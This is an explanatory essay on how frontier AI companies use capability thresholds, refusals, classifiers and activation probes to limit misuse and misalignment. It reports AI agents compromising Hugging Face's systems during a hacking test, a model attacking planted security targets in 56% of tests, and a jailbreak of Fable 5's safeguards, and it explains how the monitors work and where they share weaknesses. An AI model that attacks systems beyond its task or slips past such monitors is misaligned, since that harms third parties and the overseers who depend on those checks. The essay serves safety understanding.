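# Safeguards on powerful AI models and the trade-off of public access

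## What are AI safeguards, and when do companies add them?

An AI safeguard is any measure that makes harm from an AI model less likely. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter what people type and what the model answers, watch accounts for signs of abuse, or limit who can use the model. Pharmacies similarly let anyone buy aspirin but require a prescription for morphine.

Most of the argument about safeguards concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given moment. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, the OpenAI GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models, so a model no longer qualifies once better ones arrive.

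### Misuse and unauthorised action

Two things can go wrong with such a model. A person may use it to do harm, such as by having it write code for a break-in at a bank. Or the model may take actions that neither its developer nor its user intended or authorised, which researchers call misalignment. In a minor case, an assistant program asked to free some disk space might delete the family photographs. In a serious case in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks step by step with little supervision) compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a test of hacking skill. OpenAI describes the incident in *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of preparing the model GPT-6 Astra for release.

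Misuse and loss of control can require different safeguards. Identity checks keep some criminals away from a model, but they don't stop it from going wrong on its developer's own machines before release. OpenAI therefore uses safeguards throughout a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists sealed-off test environments during research; alignment tests and close monitoring while OpenAI's own staff use a model; and protection against both dangers at public release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that misuse depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them, and that loss of control depends on how carefully it trains the model and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

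### Five terms

Misuse is hard to block because so much knowledge is *dual use*, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. A request to find the weak point in a payroll program may come from the company's own security staff or from a thief, and the wording can be identical.

Developers therefore try to judge *uplift*, the help a model gives a malicious person beyond what other available tools would. A chatbot that repeats the warning on a bottle of bleach gives a poisoner no uplift. Anthropic says its Mythos-class models, a tier it introduced in April 2026, carry a substantial risk of uplift in hacking and research biology.

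A *classifier* is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and can block them, much as a spam filter does with incoming email. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, if a chatbot refuses to teach someone lock-picking, that person might ask for a story in which a burglar explains it to his nephew. The jailbreak has succeeded if the story contains working instructions.

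All of these measures are easiest to enforce when the developer runs the model on its own computers. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, and the developer can no longer refuse requests. Google DeepMind warns that releasing a model's weights may let people remove any safeguards that came with it. Theft of the weights can have the same result, so developers combine limits on use with security to protect the weights.

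### One trained model, several versions

A company can offer the same model with different safeguards to different groups of users. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together, using the same underlying model and charging the same price. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead of Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers without the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry restrictions but keep the cybersecurity ones.

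According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered a classifier, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. OpenAI planned a similar split for GPT-6 Astra. It would reserve advanced cybersecurity work at first for a group of testers and later for defenders in an access programme named Daybreak Blue.

If safeguards are a layer on top of the model, testing the public version may reveal more about the safeguards than about the model. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI therefore measures dangerous abilities on a version that almost never refuses, equipped with the best tools the company can provide. It treats the result as a lower bound on what determined users could get the model to do, then assesses the safeguards separately.

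### Capability thresholds

Companies use the results of such tests to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which the company promises stronger safeguards. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of a dozen companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight had written down conditions for halting development.

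Companies wrote these policies voluntarily, but lawmakers have since used them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance.

Three frameworks govern most of the models that matter here, but the companies behind them do not watch for the same risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July 2026. OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and was still applying its thresholds to Astra in September 2026. Google DeepMind's framework reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

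| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons; at a higher level, a substitute for the scarce experts needed for new ones | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: help to an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or the full engineering cycle without human intervention | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale; a lower level for significant harm. Also covers nuclear and radiological threats |
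| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical levels | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Replacement of the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress | High: equal to a capable mid-career engineer as assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | A substantial acceleration of AI progress; at a higher level, full automation of any Google team that works on AI capabilities |
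| Misaligned models | Heavy reliance on a system that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting effects | No separate threshold; a safeguards report on misalignment for models that can act alone over long periods and rate High or Critical elsewhere | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company cannot rule out a loss of human control |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | No threshold since 2025 | An exploratory level |

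The empty cell for Anthropic under cyberattacks is surprising, since hacking is the danger for which it restricted Fable 5 most visibly. Anthropic says in its policy that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and it evidently added the hacking classifiers without a threshold in the table that called for them. A threshold can guarantee that a company responds to a danger it foresaw, but a company may also act without one.

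The companies measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the measured uplift from shrinking just because several companies now sell equally capable models.

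Under OpenAI's two levels, a High model significantly increases existing risks, while a Critical model opens a new route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if without human help it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. (A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker.) It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On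 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model.

### Who decides

All three companies judge themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. Every three to six months they approve a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of the company's models and the reasons for going ahead anyway. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust get a vote only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway.

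OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the decision and may do so without the group. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In August 2026, a dispute arose over how much expertise supports this process. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, along with OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

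Google DeepMind's framework assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who that is. Its governance section is one paragraph long. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the 2026 version as an improvement overall, but calls that section thin and finds little accountability to anyone outside the company.

### When the safeguards are not ready

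On paper, OpenAI has the strictest rule. It may not release a model rated High until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not specified this in April 2025. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

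OpenAI had planned to work out its safeguards for a Critical model before it had one, but it worked them out when it already had Astra. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current framework and would revise the framework. It delayed parts of Astra's development in the meantime, and in September it judged the new safeguards sufficient for release.

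Google DeepMind promises less. If a model crosses a misuse threshold and the safeguards on its use are inadequate, the company promises only not to release it externally. Google's staff may keep using and developing the model if the company judges its weights adequately protected. For the AI research and misalignment thresholds, the company also promises to block risky internal uses when safeguards are inadequate. It aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model crosses a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

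Anthropic's position has changed the most. From 2023, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable, and to pause if those safeguards were late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included this commitment, but the company dropped it in version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

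Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and this promise lapses once it no longer believes the lead is significant. The second is when all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Both apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If a model crosses only the weapons thresholds, the company must apply certain protections, including classifiers, but has not promised to wait. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

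Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen" and that it will often lack the information to tell whether its two conditions apply, so it will have to rely heavily on its own judgement. Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He told Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, that the companies had brought the race on themselves by stalling regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

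Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take other companies' safeguards into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than that rival. Google DeepMind may count weak safeguards on a similarly capable public model as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. A model's abilities still determine when safeguards are required, but how strong they must be now depends partly on what other companies do.

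Some of the smaller revisions in these two years narrowed the companies' frameworks, and others strengthened them. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies. Google DeepMind, however, added lower thresholds in April 2026 and recommended stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

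Anthropic plans a further policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It has already gone beyond any fixed list of thresholds by pausing the general release of new advanced models. Amodei announced the pause on 30 November 2026, saying it would let the company's safety measures keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

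## Why would a more capable model need more safeguards?

The companies' thresholds rest on an argument that can sound too obvious to spell out. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A more capable model lets a malicious person do more harm than the tools already available would.
2. It also attracts more people who want to misuse it, and they try harder.
3. The harm that a developer accepts from a model should not grow as the model improves.
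4. Therefore each attempt at misuse must have a smaller chance of getting past the safeguards.

Tests and experience can support or undermine the first two premises. The third is a value judgement, and someone could reject it because they think a more useful model is worth a little more danger. Anthropic does not hold to it strictly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rated the risk of a catastrophe involving new chemical or biological weapons as low, "but higher than for any previous model", and the company released the model anyway. The argument still works with a weaker third premise, that accepted harm should grow more slowly than the model's power to cause it.

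### Expected harm

A short formula shows how much stronger the safeguards must become:

expected harm = malicious attempts × chance that one gets past the safeguards × added harm of a success

Suppose people try to misuse a model 1,000 times a year, 1 attempt in 100 gets past its safeguards, and each success does $1 million of damage that the person could not have done without the model. Expected harm is $10 million a year. If the next model raises the damage per success to $10 million, expected harm rises to $100 million a year unless the share of attempts that succeed falls to 1 in 1,000. If the next model also attracts twice as many attempts, that share must fall to 1 in 2,000 to keep expected harm at $10 million.

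In this sense, safeguards should be proportional to capability. Their failure rate must fall by the same factor as the product of attempts and added harm rises. Nobody knows the true values, and test scores can't replace them, because a model that scores twice as high on a hacking test does not necessarily do twice the damage.

### One skill for gene therapy and for weapons

Some of Anthropic's evidence for the first premise comes from a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which do not cause disease. Gene therapies use them to carry DNA into a patient's cells, but a modified virus can do this only if its outer shell still assembles properly. Dyno Therapeutics, which develops such shells, supplied 1,000 unpublished sequences, each altered by a short insertion. AI models had to estimate how likely each was to assemble. They received no labelled examples from the test set and could submit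 their answers only once.

Mythos 5 had the highest median score under every condition. Anthropic had not trained it for the task, but it beat a simple use of ESM-2, an AI model built for proteins, by reasoning from its general knowledge of biology. A gene therapist could use this skill to throw out bad designs before testing them in the lab. Anthropic warns that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Medicine has long had this problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

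The shell test is good evidence of dual use, but it only weakly supports the idea that capability jumped suddenly, because every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onward beat the same baseline. Mythos 5 stood out most when the testers supplied data from a different type of the virus, which made the earlier models do worse but did not hurt Mythos 5's performance. Shell assembly is also the easiest viral trait to predict in this setting, and Anthropic calls success on the test "necessary but insufficient" for predicting the properties of new viral shells.

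A second exercise came closer to measuring uplift. Anthropic paired three plant-disease specialists and three general microbiologists with experts in using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence of rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. Graders thought those two teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams is a small sample, but the result suggests that the model made up for missing expertise.

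In another trial, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded team of weapons experts but could not replace most world-class specialists. The company could not check whether the model's biological designs would work.

Hacking ability is easier to check because testers can run the attack. In expert-led tests, OpenAI found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chain them together to run commands on the underlying computer.

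### Who tries, and how hard

Anthropic expects the abilities of Mythos-class models to attract determined attackers, because criminals can make money from cyberattacks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". On biology, the company cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state can pay people to look for a jailbreak for months, long after a casual user might have given up.

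This premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes abuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and the cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, all less capable than the Mythos class. Fable's safeguards may have sent attackers elsewhere, or the weaker models may have been good enough for them. Anthropic did see AI increase the speed, scale and depth of attacks. Harm can therefore rise even if the number of attackers stays the same, because each can go after more targets.

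Safeguards can also discourage people from attempting attacks. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* recommends making attacks difficult, expensive and risky, so that only the most determined attackers persist. These attackers are probably more skilled than those who give up, so there may be fewer attempts, but the average attempt may be more likely to succeed.

### Layers, blocked requests and money

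When people call for "proportionally more" safeguards, they may mean more layers of protection, more blocked requests, or more money and staff, and any one of these can increase without the others.

Anthropic combines trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring, an approach called "defense in depth". Suppose each layer misses 10% of malicious attempts and the layers fail independently, so that getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next. Two layers then miss 1% of attempts and three miss 0.1%. One more layer would therefore offset a tenfold rise in added harm, and three more would offset a thousandfold rise, so the number of layers needs to grow far more slowly than the harm.

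In practice, layers of safeguards may share weaknesses. Suppose 5% of attempts use a method that defeats all three layers, while the layers work independently against the other 95% and let through 0.1% of them. About 5.1% of all attempts would then succeed.

| Layers | Chance of getting through if all failures are independent | Chance if 5% of attempts defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
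| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

A fourth layer would barely help, and even a hundred layers would leave the chance at 5%. The developer would do much better to work on the shared weakness, because halving its chance to 2.5% would cut the three-layer total to about 2.6%.

These percentages are invented, but shared weaknesses do exist. For example, someone who steals a model's weights escapes every filter on the developer's servers. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

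A layer of safeguards can also be missing from some conversations. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

A more capable model can make more kinds of request dangerous, so its safeguards may need to block more requests. On earlier models, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to divert most biology and chemistry requests, partly because models had become better at real scientific work. It also made the *safety margin* much larger than at any earlier launch. The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through.

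Better classifiers can reverse that increase by distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new classifier handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model, while still generally catching harmful and dual-use research. The change did not make Fable 5 itself less capable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports another drop with the more capable Fable 5.2. Blocks fell by 55% from Fable 5.1 in early testing, without any loss of protection, according to Anthropic.

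Improving safeguards takes people and time. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers also spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards.

Running a classifier can cost much less than developing it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a version that raised refusals by 0.38% and needed moderately more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor as practical and efficient, after more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it. Anthropic has added staff and testing as its models have become more capable, but doubling a safeguards team does not necessarily halve the chance of failure.

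### Harm beyond existing tools

One objection is that a model's abilities do not matter if people can already do the same harm without them. Researchers call the danger a model adds *marginal risk*. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could counter that risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

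Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of open-weight models and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own preliminary assessments, they judged that the added risk from automated searches for software flaws was low at the time. They considered the risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent considerable, because users could tailor an image model to a particular person and run the software on a phone. A small image generator could therefore add more danger than a much larger language model, so general capability is a poor guide to how strong a safeguard should be unless someone also specifies the harm.

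Supporters of regulation accept much of this. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) would call a capability dangerous only if access to it raised the risk of harm significantly above what it would be without the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk.

People disagree more about the burden of proof. In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argued that governments should restrict general-purpose models only when they have confident evidence of harm. It also argued that the best models at the time gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Astra's results show that this second claim is out of date, at least for hacking. Kapoor and colleagues' low rating for flaw-finding depended on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically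 as models improved.

Under the marginal approach, a model may need weaker safeguards as other tools gain the same abilities. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real software flaw. If a jailbroken model had discovered it in December 2021, and we assume no other tool could have, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak wouldn't help an attacker. Anthropic applied similar reasoning after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 and had it identify several software flaws. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

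However, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope if each new model is compared with models already on the market, some of which lack sufficient safeguards. If ten companies in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the ten increases add up to a large one. The fixed baselines in the companies' frameworks avoid this problem, but they can lead a company to restrict help that anyone can get elsewhere.

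### Help for defenders

A model that finds security flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. If defenders improve as quickly as attackers, a more capable model need not increase the damage at all. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests that making society more resistant to harm could be one of the main uses of safe frontier models. Kapoor and colleagues expected AI to favour the defenders of a computer system in one respect, because defenders have better access to the system than outsiders do. They also noted that attackers have an old advantage, because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them.

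Whether a capability helps defenders or attackers more depends on the task. Anthropic judges that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more, so it wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find. It aims to block the automatic writing of attack code and searches for complex flaws that other models can't find. It also blocks ransomware, which has little defensive value. A single limit on "cybersecurity capability" would treat all these tasks alike. The defenders' advantage is a good reason to set safeguards by task and give vetted defenders more access, but not to leave every ability unrestricted.

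Biology has outside defences too. AI Frontiers notes that companies selling synthetic biology services can control the ingredients for weapons. But a capable model may weaken such defences. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that would assemble into a dangerous virus and evade the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders. For two of ten viruses, Mythos 5 produced viable designs that evaded at least one screening method. This result is below Anthropic's threshold for even low concern, but a developer cannot assume that outside defences will remain effective as its models improve.

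### Models that refuse more reliably

A more capable model might also be better at recognising tricks, which would provide some of the extra protection it needs. The older evidence for this was weak. A 2022 study cited in *Scaling Trends* (2024) compared just three sizes of language model and found only a weak correlation between size and resistance to attack. Attackers also benefit from progress, since they can use more computing power or a larger model to write their attacks.

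OpenAI's recent figures are more encouraging. On its set of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got past the model itself fell from 41% to 8.5%. By the earlier formula, this almost fivefold drop would offset a similar rise in attempts or added harm, but not a tenfold one. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques, so it did not come from greater capability alone. Refusals are themselves a safeguard, and a company that improves them may be able to rely less on its classifiers.

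### Danger without a malicious user

Filters on users do little to stop a misaligned model. The expected-harm formula still applies to such a model, but the number of tasks replaces the number of malicious attempts, and the relevant chance is that the model oversteps its authority during a task and nobody stops it in time. If a model carries out a million tasks a day and this happens in one out of a million tasks, it will happen about once a day.

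A more capable model is not necessarily more likely to overstep. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether they would attack those instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the planted targets in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. But a model that is better at hacking can do more damage when it does overstep, so OpenAI also runs monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI does not regard the monitors as a replacement for good alignment, and it wants future models to behave well enough never to trigger them.

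Filters on users can still indirectly affect misalignment. Fable 5 also has a classifier for requests about building frontier AI models, such as work on the systems used to train them. Anthropic added this classifier because the company worries about speeding up other developers whose models could pose similar dangers with weaker safeguards.

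## How do the safeguards on a public model work together?

Suppose someone pastes the source code of a payroll program into an AI model and asks it to find the security flaws. Because the wording rarely shows whether the person means harm, developers check such a request several times, using different information each time:

1. The model may refuse, because its developer trained it to refuse certain requests.
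2. A classifier checks the request.
3. A classifier checks the answer as the model writes it.
4. If a classifier blocks the exchange, a less capable model may answer instead.
5. If the account has a worrying history, the developer may apply stricter settings to it.
6. Automated systems, and sometimes people, later search the account's activity for patterns of misuse.

The layers don't always act in this order. For example, a classifier can block a request before the model has written anything.

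### Trained refusals

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company trained Astra to turn down harmful hacking and biology requests, including disguised ones. Some of the training used simulated tasks, modelled on real sessions, that required Astra to act safely as well as answer safely. An agent can do harm by running a command even if everything it writes to the user is harmless.

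A trained refusal covers certain requests within a subject, not the whole subject. The policy in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) let anyone use the model to look for flaws in code as long as a person directed the work, so the model would normally answer the payroll request. The policy prohibited long automated searches for flaws and chained attacks on other people's live systems.

Refusals need no second model, but they depend on the same model that a jailbreak is designed to manipulate. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. A shared weakness can make extra layers almost useless, so this separation may matter as much as the quality of either layer.

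### Checking the request and the answer

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* used two classifiers, one for the request and one for the answer. After each token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a set level. Users could therefore read a reply as it appeared instead of waiting for a check of the whole text.

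Checking the answer helps with the payroll request, because the same question could produce a list of bugs with repairs or a working attack. But an answer can be hard to judge without the request. "Leave it at 30 degrees overnight" is baking advice after a question about dough and might be harmful after a question about bacteria. The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore used an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the answer together with the request. This needed about 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers.

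According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Fable's classifiers check the user's latest message along with files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected services. A user can therefore trigger a block with text that someone else wrote.

### How to build a classifier

Anthropic begins with a *constitution*, a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to restrict. Its 2025 example for chemical weapons allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed topics matter as much as the restricted ones, because without them the classifier learns to block anything that sounds like chemistry.

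Next, the researchers take a language model that has not learned to refuse and have it write sample requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translate and rephrase these samples, and have a model invent new jailbreak attempts. They also add many ordinary, harmless requests, which in 2025 came from contractors rather than Anthropic's users. Finally, they train a small language model on the labelled examples.

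The classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks it. In an invented example, 10,000 people ask about computer code and 10 of them are malicious. With a high threshold, the classifier might stop 6 of the 10 and also block 20 harmless requests. With a lower threshold, it might stop 9 of the 10 but block 500 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of the blocked requests would be malicious. When malicious requests are rare, even a good classifier can block mostly innocent people.

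To compare classifiers in its 2026 paper, Anthropic set each one's threshold so that it would block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Using the same false-alarm rate makes the comparison fair, since any classifier can catch more attacks by blocking more conversations.

Because the rules are in ordinary language, a developer can change a classifier by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining it. Anthropic spent several weeks on this before its August 2026 biology update, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules.

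An urgent fix can be faster but less precise. After Amazon's researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Cheaper checks inside the model

The 2025 classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic reduced this extra computing with a two-stage design. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a more accurate classifier roughly three times its size. The small classifier could flag many harmless exchanges because a flag led only to a second check.

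A further saving came from the model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates internally while processing each token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes a text monitor, which is a second language model that reads what goes into and out of the first, from an activation monitor, or *probe*, which works directly on these internal numbers. The model has to calculate them anyway, so a probe can be very simple:

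chance of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights the probe learned in training, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1. In Anthropic's example, a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier research in which probes often detected trouble sooner than text classifiers.

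A single odd token can make a probe's score jump, so Anthropic averaged the score over 16 tokens during training. Another problem is that if the training labels mark a conversation as harmful from its first word when it only turns harmful later, the probe learns to rate harmless openings as harmful. Anthropic therefore gave most weight in training to the points where the probe's harm score was highest, so the penalty for rating a harmless opening as harmless was small.

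Pairing a probe with a text classifier comes closer to the independent layers that make defence in depth effective, and this advantage may be as important as the probe's low cost. On a set of jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

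In the final design, a probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier. The system then bases its decision on a combined score that gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the classifier.

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Real requests refused |
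|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper compares its final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but most of that improvement came from Anthropic's later version of the older pair, which already refused only 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage design without probes. The new design's large gain is in cost, since the final system would add less than 1% to the cost of running a model if the older pair still added 23.7%.

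All of these figures are for classifiers that screen for a narrow range of weapons-related content, so they are weak evidence of how often a classifier for all of cybersecurity would interrupt people. Fable 5's much broader set of classifiers triggered in up to 5% of sessions at launch.

### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers in July 2026 with the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and kept them for Astra. It uses them in higher-risk cases. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI has to retrain the classifiers for each new model because activation patterns differ between models. Probes have to run at every token, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection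 of Cyber Misuse* argues that this is practical only if a developer builds them into the software that runs the model.

All conversations also go through a two-tier check. The first tier is a fast classifier that determines whether the conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's written threat categories, decides which category the answer falls into and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI's first tier therefore screens by subject rather than for signs of an attack, as Anthropic's first stage does. The payroll request would probably reach OpenAI's second tier whoever sent it, because it is plainly about security. The second tier could let through a list of bugs, but the system would block a series of linked exploits unless the user belonged to OpenAI's verified access programme.

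### The safety margin

Anthropic classifies cybersecurity requests as benign, ambiguous or harmful. Its classifiers for Fable 5 blocked harmful and ambiguous requests, as well as probably benign ones that fell within a safety margin.

Anthropic widened this margin for Fable 5 partly to save time. Using a crude but cautious classifier allowed it to release Fable 5's other abilities while it worked on a more precise classifier. Anthropic estimates that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

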